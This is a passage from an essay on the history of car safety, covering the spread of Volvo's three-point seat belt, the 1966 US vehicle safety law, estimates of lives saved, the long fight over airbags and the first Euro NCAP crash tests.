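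Volvo could collect so many cases because its guarantee brought damaged cars back to its dealers. *A Statistical Traffic Accident Analysis* (Asberg, Bohlin and colleagues, 1973) describes the procedure in a follow-up study under the same conditions. When an owner brought in a damaged car for repair, a Volvo employee at the dealership took measurements and interviewed the owner.

Almost all the cars had belts, but only 26% of the belts were in use. Unbelted occupants died in crashes across the whole speed range, while no belted occupant died in a crash below 60 mph. The belt reduced injuries by between 0 and 90%, depending on the speed and the type of injury, and was fully effective in keeping people inside the car. It also caused some slight injuries, mostly bruises and single cracked ribs.

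Bohlin's finding that no belted people died applied only below 60 mph, and most of the 37,511 people in his study wore no belt. *Value of Belts*, a 1968 report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, gives 51 deaths and mentions unbelted people dying at speeds as low as 12 mph. Popular accounts often exaggerate Bohlin's results. SlashGear's *Why Volvo Gave Away The Use Of Their Most Valuable Invention* says all 37,511 people wore three-point belts and none died.

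The same newspaper report allows a rough check. Of the 42,813 people it covers, 2,445 were killed or injured, 360 with belts and 2,085 without. If 26% of those in front wore belts and nobody in the back did, about 9,750 people wore belts, and 3.7% of them were killed or injured, compared with 6.3% of the other 33,060. That is a reduction of about 40%, a little below the 50% or more that Bohlin later gave as the study's overall result.

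People chose whether to wear a belt, so belted and unbelted occupants may have differed in other ways. Cautious drivers might buckle up and also have less severe crashes, although Bohlin's comparison at similar speeds allows for some of that. Older people wore belts more often and are easier to injure, which would make the belt look less effective than it was. Customers probably also forgot to mention small injuries. When Volvo recorded every bruise and scratch in its 1973 study, the measured reduction in injuries fell to 32%. A later sample, weighted towards severe crashes, showed a reduction of 24% for all injuries but 68% for serious and fatal ones.

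The study also could not show that Bohlin's belt was better than other belts, because it compared wearing one with wearing no belt. A British study from about the same time found little difference between three-point and diagonal belts. In 1976 a Dutch institute found no clear difference between three-point and lap belts. Bohlin replied that such studies mixed good three-point belts with bad ones, and that most three-point belts on sale in the 1960s had serious design faults. His explanation is plausible, but he was defending his own design.

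### How the three-point belt spread

Seat belts spread quickly in Sweden. By 1962 the National Road Board estimated that more than 60% of cars had them in the front seats. Most were diagonal belts, and nearly all the three-point belts were in Volvos. Bohlin thought Volvo's decision to make belts standard had pushed its competitors to act, but if it did, most of their belts were not three-point belts.

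Several manufacturers preferred the Y-shaped belt because it was easier to install and market. Klippan did not adopt Volvo's geometry until 1964. In 1966, new Swedish rules prohibited diagonal belts in seats next to a door. They also required straps to stay in position under load, which in practice ruled out the Y-shaped belt. Bohlin said these rules largely adopted Volvo's approach. His 1981 paper also gives dates that show how far Volvo stayed ahead of Swedish law. The reels in the table take up slack and lock when the car stops suddenly.

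| Equipment | Standard in Volvos | Required in Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Three-point belts, front seats | 1959 | 1969 models |
| Belts, rear seats | 1967 | 1970 models |
| Self-locking reels, front seats | 1968 | 1974 models |
| Self-locking reels, rear seats | 1971 | 1975 models |

Volvo made the belt standard in its American cars in 1963. From January 1968, a federal safety standard required upper-body belts in new American cars. Bohlin believed that his 1967 study played a decisive part in regulators' decision not to drop that requirement. The rule did not require a single continuous belt, so a carmaker could hold the chest with a separate shoulder strap instead. West Germany required belts in new cars only from 1974, according to the German patent office's *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, and lap belts were still allowed in some rear seats in Germany until 2004.

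The open patent therefore explains little about when the belt spread. If Volvo offered the design to everyone in 1959, most rivals ignored the offer for at least five years, and the largest changes came when governments set rules. The unenforced patent gave carmakers no reason to fit the belt, and its main effect may have been to remove an objection to those rules. Sweden's 1966 standard favoured Volvo's geometry, and regulators might well have hesitated to adopt it if it had forced competitors to pay Volvo royalties.

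Getting people to wear belts took even longer. In Volvos in Sweden, front-seat belt use rose from about 25% in the mid-1960s to 70% in recent models just before the country made it compulsory in January 1975. Much of the increase came from the reel and a "fasten seat belt" reminder, and Volvo found that the reminder had the larger effect. The law then raised use to 95%. Australia had decided to make belt use compulsory around 1970, and Bohlin believed that his study had been decisive there too. West Germany followed in 1976, but use stayed around 60% until the government introduced a 40-mark fine in 1984. Use then rose above 90%.

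### What Volvo gained

Volvo's reputation for safety has lasted for decades, but it is hard to tell how many extra cars the company sold because of the belt. The belt was standard, so there are no separate orders to count, as there were for Ford's optional belts. Customers were sceptical of it at first. Volvo's dealers gave an award to the seat as the feature that had done most for sales in 1964.

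The belt may later have helped Volvo by attracting buyers who cared about safety. In a 1978 survey of 84,000 American motorists for NHTSA, 44.6% of Volvo drivers were wearing belts, compared with 18.5% of people in all cars equipped with them. Bohlin credited the comfort of Volvo's belts, but careful drivers may also have been more likely to buy a Volvo. The same uncertainty applies to the death rates he reported for Sweden in 1979, which were about 9 occupants per 100,000 Volvos and 19 per 100,000 cars of all makes.

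Volvo would have kept most of this advantage without royalties, because it could let competitors copy the belt and still be known as the company that had fitted it first. Priceonomics, a business website, points out that sharing the design suited Volvo's brand, which made it easier for the company to be generous.

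## The 1966 US car safety law and what it changed

Volvo's president could decide to fit seat belts in every car, but no federal law required American carmakers to do the same. Between 1964 and 1966, Congress took much of that decision away from the industry.

### Why Congress acted

Some states passed laws requiring seat belts before Congress acted in 1966. Howard Pyle of the National Safety Council, which campaigned for careful driving, told senators that these laws were the main reason carmakers had adopted belts, according to Weingroff's *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*. Pyle wanted the states to keep responsibility for road safety, so he had a motive to credit their laws.

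A 1964 law then limited the federal government to buying cars with safety devices that its purchasing agency specified. In June 1965 the agency published 17 standards for the 1967 models, covering features such as padded dashboards, safer door latches and steering columns that absorb an impact. Carmakers did not have to fit the same equipment to the cars they sold to the public. Ralph Nader complained that the agency had weakened the standards after letting company engineers comment on the final draft right up to printing.

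In March 1965 Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened hearings on the federal role in traffic safety. Nearly 48,000 Americans had died in road accidents in 1964. Deaths per 100 million miles driven, which had been falling for decades, had risen from 5.3 in 1962 to 5.7.

GM's leaders testified to senators in July. In testimony quoted by the Cry Wolf Project, the chairman, Frederic Donner, said that in a competitive market, devices such as turn signals and seat belts had to stay optional until a very high proportion of customers chose them, unless there were compelling reasons to make them standard. About six in seven buyers had declined the belts in Ford's 1956 campaign, so by Donner's sales test those belts would have stayed optional. According to Time, Senator Robert Kennedy was angry that none of GM's top executives had seen a Cornell survey that criticised the company's door hinges. Ten years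 earlier, GM had refused to help pay for Cornell's crash research.

### Nader and General Motors

Nader, a lawyer who had worked on road safety as a part-time consultant to the Labor Department, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. The first chapter described how the rear of Chevrolet's Corvair could suddenly break away, leaving the car uncontrollable and liable to roll over. The rest of the book attacked the belief that careless drivers were the main problem. Nader accepted that drivers make mistakes, but argued that a car should protect people when they do, and that changing a design is faster and cheaper than getting every driver to behave perfectly. He also accused insurers of knowing which designs injured people and keeping that information from the public.

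The National Safety Council replied that Nader had neglected seat belt use, and that better design could not be fully effective unless people wore their belts. Later events confirmed this criticism.

GM hired private detectives to investigate Nader. They asked his acquaintances about his personal life but found nothing to discredit him. The press exposed the investigation in early March 1966, and on 22 March GM's president, James Roche, apologised to Nader at a nationally televised hearing of Ribicoff's subcommittee. The publicity made Nader's book a bestseller.

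The scandal probably made the law stronger, but it did not create it. President Johnson sent Congress a bill on 2 March, before GM had admitted to the investigation. According to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022), critics in Congress thought the bill too slow because it would have required nothing before the 1970 models. The carmakers at first wanted no bill, then one that let them and the states set the standards. After the scandal they accepted mandatory standards but still wanted a major role for the states. The trade paper *Automotive News* reported that the House of Representatives toughened its version so that it would not appear to have sold out to the industry.

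Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously, and Johnson signed it on 9 September 1966.

### How a federal safety standard works

The Act created the agency that became NHTSA in 1970 and gave it until the end of January 1967 to issue its first standards. The standards had to be practicable and objective, and they had to meet the need for safety. Mashaw and Harfst write in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that Congress meant safety to take priority over cost. Congress also expected the agency to make carmakers develop technology they would not have pursued on their own.

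A standard can set the result a car must achieve in a test and leave the design to the manufacturer, as the rules for steering columns do. The column was once essentially a rigid pole attached to the front structure of the car. In a head-on crash, the driver flew forwards onto it while the crumpling front of the car pushed it back towards the driver.

An energy-absorbing steering column has tubes that slide into one another. The section in the engine compartment shortens so that damage to the front of the car does not push the steering wheel back toward the driver. The section in front of the driver collapses when the driver hits it, and a device such as crushable mesh slows the collapse to a safer rate.

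Two federal standards cover the steering column. The first limits the force on a block that imitates an adult's torso to 2,500 pounds when the block strikes the steering assembly at 15 mph. The second limits the column's movement towards the driver to five inches when the car hits a barrier at 30 mph. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a study for NHTSA, counts about five types of energy-absorbing device that carmakers developed. Crash data showed none of them to be significantly better than the others, so the government lost nothing by leaving the choice of design to engineers.

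A car can pass the test and still protect some people poorly. The block moves straight ahead, so the test provides little information about a driver who hits the wheel at an angle. A force that a healthy adult can withstand may also be too much for an older person.

Every carmaker had to meet the same deadline, 1 January 1968. Carmakers certify their own cars, and the government does not approve a design before sale as the FAA does for aircraft. A company that broke a standard faced a fine of up to $1,000 per violation, capped at $400,000 for a related series of violations. The Act also made patents from federally funded safety research free for anyone to use, which removed the kind of obstacle that Volvo's patent might have posed.

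Carmakers had developed the new steering column before any federal standard required it in cars sold to the public. GM, Chrysler and American Motors fitted it to all the 1967 cars they built in the United States and Canada, and every 1968 passenger car had one. But the government had already announced that it wanted such columns in the 1967 cars it bought, and Congress was debating a wider law, so the companies may have been preparing for regulation.

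Light trucks and vans are a better test of what carmakers would do without a mandate, because the column standards did not cover them until September 1981. Some manufacturers still adopted the new column quickly. Volkswagen's van apparently had it in 1970, and all of GM's and Jeep's light trucks had it in 1973. The slowest manufacturers did not fit it to some of their vehicles until the 1981 deadline, more than a decade after they had fitted it to their cars.

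### From rules to recalls

NHTSA soon had trouble imposing new standards. Between 1968 and 1978 it lost six of the ten court cases about its rules. Judges wanted evidence from real roads that a technology was practicable. The agency could hardly supply this for devices that few cars yet had, which were the ones that most needed a rule. No major new standard for passenger cars took effect between 1974 and 1986.

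Recalls were easier to defend in court. Carmakers had recalled faulty cars before the Act, but often quietly. During the safety debate, according to Time, GM spent $3 million, or $2 a car, recalling 1.5 million cars because slush could freeze the accelerator in place. The Act required carmakers to tell owners about safety defects, and a 1974 amendment made them pay for the repairs. Courts let NHTSA order a recall if a safety-related part had failed more than a few times, even without proof of a crash. The number of vehicles recalled rose from about 15 million in 1966–1970 to more than 39 million in 1976–1980.

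A recall repairs a faulty part, but it does not improve a design that is dangerous even when every part works. In a federal survey published in 2008, vehicle condition accounted for only 2.4% of accidents, and some of those involved worn tyres or brakes rather than manufacturing defects.

NHTSA began writing more rules again around 2000, but by then it mostly required equipment that carmakers were already fitting or planning to fit. Mashaw and Harfst think that much of this equipment might have spread to nearly every car without the rules, but warn that people may have died because the agency waited for the industry. The 1966 Act was meant to produce new safety devices, while these later rules made the last carmakers adopt existing ones.

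### The estimate of 613,501 lives saved

Kahane estimated that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. The yearly figure rose from 115 in 1960 to 27,621 in 2012.

The method starts with the people who died and works out how many more would have died in less safe cars. Suppose that 381 drivers wearing three-point belts died in frontal crashes, in cars that also had airbags and energy-absorbing steering columns. Earlier NHTSA studies had found that airbags cut such deaths by 25.3%, so without airbags 381 ÷ 0.747 = 510 drivers would have died. Belts cut deaths by 42%, so without airbags or belts 510 ÷ 0.58 = 879 would have died. Energy-absorbing columns cut deaths by 12.1%, so if the cars had also had rigid columns, 879 ÷ 0.879 = 1,000 would have died. The three devices together therefore saved 619 people.

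Kahane applied this kind of calculation to federal records of fatal crashes since 1975 and extended the estimates back to 1960. The estimates do not isolate what regulation achieved, because they include equipment that carmakers fitted before a standard required it and equipment that no standard ever required, such as devices that tighten a seat belt at the start of a crash.

| Technology | Lives saved, 1960–2012 | How it spread |
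|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | 329,715 | Optional from the 1950s; later required by law |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | 79,989 | In most American-made 1967 cars, before the 1968 rule |
| Improved door locks | 42,135 | Mostly introduced in the 1960s under industry standards that the federal rule later adopted |
| Electronic stability control | 6,169 | In many vehicles before it became universal in new ones in 2012 |

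These figures give only a rough idea of how much of the progress was voluntary. Kahane's yearly estimates for 1960 to 1967, before any federal standard took effect, add up to 1,829 lives saved, or 0.3% of the total. That greatly understates voluntary progress, because the better locks and columns in those cars kept saving lives for years afterward. But counting everything carmakers fitted early as voluntary would overstate it, since they often knew that a rule was coming.

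Seat belts accounted for more than half of the lives saved, but this took laws requiring people to wear them. Belts had been compulsory equipment in new cars since 1968, yet only 19% of Americans wore them in 1985, when New York became the first state to require it, according to Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*. By 1995, when 49 states had some kind of belt law, about 68% did. Kahane's estimate of the lives saved by safety technology rose from 4,835 in 1984 to over 11,000 in 1988, mainly because people began wearing the belts already in their cars.

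### Did safer cars lead to riskier driving?

Kahane's estimate assumes that people would have driven the same way in less safe cars. The economist Sam Peltzman had challenged that assumption in 1975. Drivers accept a higher risk of a crash in order to go faster, and if a belt makes a crash less harmful, they may go a little faster still. This would cause more crashes, including crashes with pedestrians, whom the belt does not protect. According to Maheshri and Winston, Peltzman compared trends before and after the 1968 standards and found no overall reduction in deaths once he took pedestrians into account.

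Drivers would have to drive much more dangerously to cancel the belt's benefit to them. If a belt reduces the chance of dying in a crash by 45%, a belted driver would need to crash 82% more often to face the same risk of death as without one. With only 10% more crashes, the driver's risk would still fall by about 40%, but the danger to pedestrians would rise by 10%.

Peltzman was also trying to measure a small effect while the mix of drivers was changing. Many cars built before the standards were still on the road, and Kahane estimates that safety technology reduced occupant deaths by only about 7% in 1974. The large generation born after the Second World War was starting to drive, and young drivers have more fatal crashes. Because the standards applied to the whole country at once, Peltzman could not compare regulated states with unregulated ones.

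Later economists could make that comparison for laws requiring seat belt use, because states passed them in different years. Maheshri and Winston review studies by Thomas Dee (1998), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003), and Mark Anderson and colleagues (2024). All three found that deaths fell by 4% to 9%. Those figures would include any extra fatal crashes among belted drivers who took more risks, so they are strong evidence that riskier driving did not cancel the whole benefit.

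Riskier driving may still have reduced the benefit. Winston, Maheshri and Fred Mannering found in 2006 that it appeared to offset the protection from early airbags and antilock brakes.

Maheshri and Winston criticize crash research more broadly. They think studies of individual crashes, which usually find that a seat belt cuts its wearer's risk of death by 40% or more, badly overstate the benefit. Police reports cover only people who crashed. Without data on other drivers, researchers cannot tell whether belts change how people drive, or whether belt wearers were more cautious to begin with. Bohlin's study of Volvos had the same problem.

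NHTSA's evaluation of the steering column compared driver and passenger deaths in frontal crashes between 1975 and 1979. For every passenger who died, 2.02 drivers died in 1966 models and 1.76 in 1968 models, a fall of 13%. If people in the newer cars had crashed twice as often, deaths among drivers and passengers would both have doubled, and the ratio would not have changed. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the column protects a driver in a crash, but it does not show whether crashes became more common. Few drivers would have taken more risks because of a column they could not see working. Peltzman's argument is more plausible for belts and brakes, which drivers notice.

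Maheshri and Winston call the flaws in crash studies "fatal", which goes too far. They also say Kahane's belt estimates came from crash tests, although he used data on real crashes. Studies of belt laws also measure something different from studies of belts. Suppose a law raises belt use from 20% to 40%, and a belt cuts its wearer's risk of death by 45%. Deaths among car occupants would then fall by only about 10%, even if nobody drove differently. Maheshri and Winston acknowledge that the studies measure different things but say this cannot explain the gap between their results. However, the difference could explain much of the gap for a study of laws such as Dee's.

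### Deaths per mile before and after the Act

The death rate on American roads was falling long before 1966. Deaths per 100 million miles fell about 3.5% a year between 1940 and 1962, from 11.4 to 5.2. The rate rose to 5.7 in 1964, then fell about 3.4% a year to 1.51 in 2002. Measured from 1962 instead of 1964, the decline to 2002 was about 3% a year. These figures show no sign that the Act made the rate fall faster, though small differences between them mean little because they come from slightly different statistical series. Maheshri and Winston also report an average decline of 3% a year from 1920 to 2010, and no decline since.

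Safer cars could still have mattered if other sources of improvement were running out, as Kahane's results suggest they were. Deaths of car and light truck occupants per mile fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012. Safer vehicles and greater belt use cut the risk by 56%. Everything else, including better roads, better medical care, less drunk driving and a smaller share of young drivers, cut it by 57%. The two reductions multiply, leaving 0.44 × 0.43, or 19%, of the original risk.

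Most of the early decline in deaths per mile came from changes outside the car. By 1975, vehicle technology had lowered the risk of death by less than 10%. Between 1983 and 2012, safer vehicles and seat belt use roughly halved the risk, while everything else reduced it by only about 16%. Without safer vehicles and seat belt use, the long decline in deaths per mile would have slowed greatly.

Deaths per mile can also fall without people being any safer over a year, if they drive more. Nader made this point in 1965. Road deaths per 100,000 Americans were 26.1 in 1940 and still 24.9 in 1964. In 2002, when 42,815 people died in a population of about 288 million, the figure was 14.9. Nearly all the decline from 1940 to 2002 therefore came after the Act, although state belt laws, better roads and carmakers' own improvements also contributed.

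## Airbags from 1969 to 1998

Most Americans did not wear seat belts, so regulators wanted "passive restraints", devices that protect people without any action on their part. The airbag was the main candidate. The government first proposed to require passive restraints in 1969, but it did not require airbags in every new car and light truck until 1998. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) is the fullest history of the dispute. Albaum, who was an executive at an insurer that campaigned for airbags and a director of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), does not claim to be neutral.

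### How an airbag works

Waters explains in *Overblown* that when a car hits a wall at 30 mph, an unbelted driver reaches the steering wheel about 0.15 seconds later. Sensors detect the sudden deceleration and set off a chemical, usually sodium azide, that fills a folded bag with nitrogen. The driver moves five inches in about 0.05 seconds, and the bag has to be full by then. Inflation takes 0.03 seconds, so the sensors have less than 0.02 seconds to react. The bag then deflates quickly to absorb the force of the impact.

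This speed also makes the airbag dangerous. Its outer edge moves at almost 190 mph as it inflates and can kill someone who is already close to it.

An airbag protects drivers who don't wear a seat belt, but much less than a belt would. NHTSA estimated in 1996 that an airbag alone cut a driver's risk of death by 13%, a lap and shoulder belt by 45%, and the two together by 50%.

### Ford's visit to the White House

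The government's 1970 rule let carmakers choose the type of passive restraint, but at the time only airbags could meet it. According to a White House memo published in Frontline's *Nixon & Detroit* (2002), GM and Chrysler had objections but accepted the rule, while Ford and American Motors "objected strenuously". In 1956, by contrast, Ford had promoted safety and GM had opposed it.

On 27 April 1971 Henry Ford II, Ford's chairman, and Lee Iacocca, its president, met President Nixon in the Oval Office. According to the transcript in PBS's *Rollover*, Iacocca said customers sent Ford thousands of letters about repairs and none about safety. He feared that costly safety equipment would help Japanese carmakers, which paid much lower wages, take Ford's customers. Henry Ford conceded that foreign companies would have to meet the same rules, so the airbag alone would not have given them a cost advantage.

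Iacocca had a better argument about timing. The rule would have forced Ford to redesign all twelve of its car lines in one year, and he wanted to redesign a third of them each year for three years.

Three days later Nixon's adviser John Ehrlichman told the transportation secretary, John Volpe, that the president wanted the rule suspended. Volpe predicted an "avalanche" of protest but complied. In September the White House cleared a weaker rule with the heads of all four big carmakers, who called it "very reasonable". Ehrlichman later testified that Nixon had also wanted an aide to ask Ford for a political contribution.

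The new rule postponed the passive restraint requirement until August 1975. Until then, carmakers could instead fit an interlock that stopped the car from starting unless people in the front had fastened their belts. Most companies chose the interlock, but drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress prohibited safety standards from requiring it or accepting it as a way to comply. After another delay, Transportation Secretary William Coleman suspended the requirement in December 1976. He thought the technology was feasible and affordable but expected the public to resist it, so he proposed a trial of up to 500,000 cars.

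### GM's airbag cars, 1974 to 1976

GM was already selling cars with airbags. Smith (1977), in *Air Bag Update*, counted about 11,000 of them on the road, including a test fleet of Chevrolets and privately owned Oldsmobiles, Buicks and Cadillacs from the 1974 to 1976 model years. GM had planned a test fleet of 1,000, so private customers probably bought about 10,000 in three years.

These poor sales do not prove that people would have rejected airbags if they had understood them. Booz, Allen and Hamilton's *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System* (1983) drew on interviews with GM dealers and consumers, and concluded that airbags would not sell until someone dealt with the fears and doubts that let people dismiss them as poor value. But NHTSA had commissioned the study to support its own airbag programme.

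Customers also had little evidence of how well airbags worked. The GM cars had covered just over 400 million miles, which Smith considered too little for statistically valid conclusions. At the national death rate of the time, ordinary cars would have been involved in about 15 deaths over that distance, far too few to detect a 13% reduction.

*Restraint Performance of the 1973-76 GM Air Cushion Restraint System* (1988) later reviewed crashes that had seriously injured people in these cars. Many of the crashes were minor or moderate and had left the passenger compartment undamaged. Tests on dummies and animals indicated that the airbag could cause such injuries if the occupant was near it when it inflated.

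### The repeal and the Supreme Court

In 1977 a new transportation secretary, Brock Adams, restored the requirement, starting with large 1982 models and covering all cars by the 1984 model year. NHTSA expected carmakers to put airbags in 60% of new cars. The other 40% would have automatic belts, which are attached to the door and move into place without any action by the occupant.

By 1981 carmakers planned to fit automatic belts to about 99% of cars, mostly a type that people could detach and never use again. Under President Reagan, NHTSA repealed the rule before it took effect. It argued that complying would cost about $1 billion and might not increase belt use much.

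The insurer State Farm challenged the repeal, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled it "arbitrary and capricious". According to the opinion on FindLaw, all nine justices agreed that NHTSA should have considered requiring airbags before it dropped the whole rule. They reasoned that if detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have stopped accepting them. Five justices also thought the agency had dismissed the benefits of those belts too quickly. The Court wrote that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag" for nearly a decade and lost.

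The court did not order NHTSA to require airbags. The agency could still have repealed the rule if it had given good reasons.

The problem arose because the rule let carmakers choose the design. That approach had worked for steering columns, but for passive restraints carmakers chose a device that protected occupants only if they left it attached.

### The 1984 compromise

In July 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a rule requiring automatic protection in new cars unless enough states passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts (Federal Register, 1984). A Department of Justice brief describes a four-year phase-in from September 1986, much like the gradual change Iacocca had requested in 1971. Nader noted in *Air Bag Decision* that only 10% of 1987 cars had to comply.

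Carmakers lobbied states to pass seat belt laws so that the federal rule requiring automatic protection would lapse. Insurers and safety groups lobbied for laws too weak to meet the federal criteria. For example, the criteria included a fine of at least $25, but New Jersey set a maximum of $20. California's law would become void if the federal government tried to count it. By April 1989 too few states had qualifying laws, so all 1990 cars had to have automatic protection.

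The lobbying may have saved more lives than the airbags did. Belt use among drivers in 19 cities rose from 14% in 1984 to 51% in 1991. Albaum attributes the increase to the state laws and the spread of automatic belts. If belted and unbelted drivers were equally likely to crash, NHTSA's effectiveness estimates imply that this increase cut driver deaths by about 18%. At the 1991 level of belt use, putting a driver's airbag in every car would have cut driver deaths by another 12%.

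### Chrysler's change of course

Airbags still sold badly as an expensive option on ordinary cars. Ford offered a driver's airbag on its 1986 Tempo and Topaz for over $800, and by February 1987 it had sold only 749 cars with one. Mercedes-Benz, whose customers were much wealthier, did not have this problem.

In March 1987 Ford persuaded NHTSA to relax the rule for cars with a driver airbag. Until September 1993, these cars could comply with an ordinary belt for the front passenger. Ford said it needed more time to solve the problems of passenger airbags, particularly the danger to children sitting too close.

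Iacocca, who by then ran Chrysler, announced in May 1988 that airbags would be standard equipment. He had opposed them for years, and Chrysler ran advertisements with the line "Who says you can't teach an old dog new tricks?" Ford announced standard airbags for some of its cars a month later. Carmakers sold just over 500,000 new cars with driver's airbags in the 1989 model year and more than 2.3 million, or 27% of all new cars, in 1990.

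News coverage of crashes helped persuade buyers. In March 1990, two Chrysler LeBarons collided head-on in Virginia and both drivers walked away, although only one was wearing a belt. Chrysler publicised the crash in a huge television campaign. By the 1994 model year, 91% of car models had airbags, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that GM was at a disadvantage because 44% of its car lines did not have them on both sides.

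In December 1991, when airbags were already spreading quickly, Congress passed a law requiring them for the driver and front passenger in all new cars and light trucks by September 1998. The carmakers' trade association supported the aim but would have preferred a performance standard to a rule requiring a specific device.

### Did buyers or regulators bring airbags into cars?

Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, studied what consumers would pay for airbags and how carmakers responded. They concluded that carmakers offered airbags because customers would pay for them, and that customers became more willing to pay as they heard about real crashes from the media and friends. Waters reports that their analysis implied that buyers valued saving a life at $3.0 million.

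Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2012), in *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life*, found that a driver's airbag prevents about 20 deaths a year for every million cars. At $3.0 million per life, this protection is worth $60 a year per car, or $600 over ten years. A passenger airbag prevents only about four deaths a year per million cars, so it is worth $120 over the same period. Waters put the cost of an airbag at around $250, so leaving injuries aside, informed buyers should have wanted the driver's airbag but not the passenger's.

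According to Waters, Mannering and Winston also argued that airbags would have become widespread without regulation. This is harder to accept, because by the 1990 model year every new car needed some kind of automatic protection, and a carmaker that left out airbags had to fit automatic belts instead. Ford's motorised belts added $150 to the cost of a car. If a driver's airbag cost $250, a company that would otherwise have fitted those belts had to recover only another $100 from the buyer.

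The timing also suggests that the rule mattered. American carmakers had sold few airbags as options, had planned almost none in 1981, and made them standard only as the 1990 deadline approached. Rohlfs and colleagues note that Chrysler gave regulation as its main reason. Buyers were learning from experience with airbag-equipped cars, which the rule had helped to put on the road.

Still, carmakers could have met the 1984 rule with automatic belts alone, which customers disliked. By 1995 about 90% of new cars had airbags on both sides, well before the deadline in the 1991 law. Airbags also spread in Europe, where no law required them. Observers expected 40% to 50% of new European cars to have driver's airbags by 1995, although good reports from America contributed to European demand. Regulation got American carmakers to act after years of resistance, and buyers then decided which device the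 carmakers would use.

Rohlfs and colleagues tried to measure how much buyers varied in the value they placed on airbags. They compared used-car prices for the model years just before and after each car model went from having no airbags to having them as standard. When airbags were rare, the price premium reflected what the keenest buyers would pay. As airbags became common, sellers had to attract less keen buyers and the premium fell.

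In 1991 a driver's airbag added between $2,000 and $8,000 to the price of a used car, in 2010 dollars. By the early 2000s the premium was negative. The median buyer valued a life saved at $6.6 million to $13.0 million, but estimates for buyers at the 25th percentile ranged from –$9.6 million to $2.9 million. A negative value means people would have paid to avoid an airbag, probably because they distrusted it.

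These estimates are imprecise, and the early premiums look too high, since Ford could hardly sell its airbag in 1987 for about $1,600 in 2010 dollars. Polls also found wide disagreement among buyers. The share willing to pay an extra $500 for an airbag rose from 29% in 1990 to 44% in 1992, so most people still would not have paid that much when Congress made airbags compulsory.

### Deaths caused by airbags

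By June 1998 NHTSA had confirmed that airbags had killed 105 people, according to *Advanced Air Bags*, Susan Dudley's Mercatus Center critique of airbag regulation. The dead were 61 children, 40 drivers and 4 adult passengers. Thirteen of the children were infants, mostly in rear-facing seats that put their heads close to the airbag. At least 40 of the older children were apparently not wearing belts, and braking before a crash could throw them towards the dashboard. Thirty of the drivers were women, and 12 of those women were no taller than 5 feet 2 inches.

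NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 3,148 people, or about 30 for every person they killed. For children, however, passenger airbags did more harm than good. IIHS found in 1996 that these airbags reduced passenger deaths in frontal crashes by 18% overall, but that deaths of children under 10 were 33% higher than expected.

NHTSA's crash test was partly responsible. It used an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30 mph crash into a rigid barrier. To stop such a heavy body in time, an airbag had to inflate with great force. Many airbags also inflated in crashes at only about 8 mph, because even crashes that slow could injure an unbelted driver.

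Waters objected that Canadians, about 95% of whom wore belts, were getting airbags designed for Americans who did not. European carmakers often used airbags that were 30% to 50% smaller. Studies of small numbers of European crashes found none of the serious problems seen in the United States.

But carmakers could use different airbags and still pass the test. NHTSA said its standard allowed designs that adjusted to belt use and the speed of the crash, and Mercedes and BMW already had airbags that inflated at different speeds depending on whether the occupant wore a belt. Carmakers had known about the danger for decades. In 1972 researchers paid by GM reported that airbags could seriously injure or kill baboons, used in place of small children.

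Competition made the problem worse because carmakers rushed to offer passenger airbags years before the law required them. Customers could see that a car had a passenger airbag but not that it might kill a child in a minor crash.

NHTSA was slow to correct the mistake. It warned parents in 1991 not to put rear-facing child seats in front of airbags, but it did not change the test until March 1997. Carmakers could then use a sled test that stopped the car more gradually, which allowed them to reduce the force of airbags by 20% to 35%. Most American 1998 models had these weaker airbags. Later in 1997, NHTSA also let people in certain risk groups have a switch fitted to turn off an airbag.

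The change might have led to the deaths of some unbelted adults. Ricardo Martinez, who ran NHTSA, later said that the agency had been "willing to lose the lives of young adults to save children". Data from 115 crashes suggested that weaker airbags had almost eliminated deaths among short women in minor crashes.

The agency had also overestimated how many lives airbags would save. In 1977 it predicted that passive restraints would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. By 1998 it expected only 3,200 once all cars and light trucks had two airbags, partly because many more people were wearing seat belts.

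Dudley argued that consumers should decide because they bear both the costs and the benefits of an airbag. That is reasonable for an adult who drives alone, but the 61 children had not chosen the car and had little say in where they sat. Dudley was more persuasive in warning that even a performance standard can lock in a bad design. Carmakers could meet the 1977 rule with belts that people would detach, and an airbag could pass the later test and still be deadly to anyone much smaller than an average man. In 1998 NHTSA proposed new tests with dummies representing a small woman, an infant, and children aged three and six.

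## Published crash tests and automatic emergency braking

American car buyers in the early 1990s could see that a car had a passenger airbag, but not how well the whole car would protect them in a crash. Published crash tests give buyers some of that information. Testers crash a new car with dummies inside, then grade it on how well the passenger compartment kept its shape, how the belts and airbags worked, and what injuries a person would probably have suffered. Buyers can compare the grades without knowing engineering.

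A car with the worst possible crash-test rating can legally stay on sale, so published ratings make cars safer only if carmakers lose customers over bad results, or expect to.

NHTSA has published test results since 1979 through its New Car Assessment Program (NCAP). IIHS, which American car insurers fund, began rating cars in its own crash tests in 1995. Euro NCAP followed in 1997. Its founders included the British, Dutch and Swedish governments, the motoring and motor sport federation FIA, and the AA, a British motoring organisation.

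### Europe's first star ratings

Euro NCAP first tested seven small cars and rated them out of four stars. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo earned three stars for protecting adults, four other cars earned two, and the Rover 100 earned one, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*. The Rover had a driver's airbag, but the dummy's head missed it and hit the front pillar.

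According to The AA's *20 years of Euro NCAP*, carmakers attacked the tests, saying that no car could earn four stars and that cars would have to be built "like battering rams" to pass. Five months later, Volvo's S40 earned four stars.

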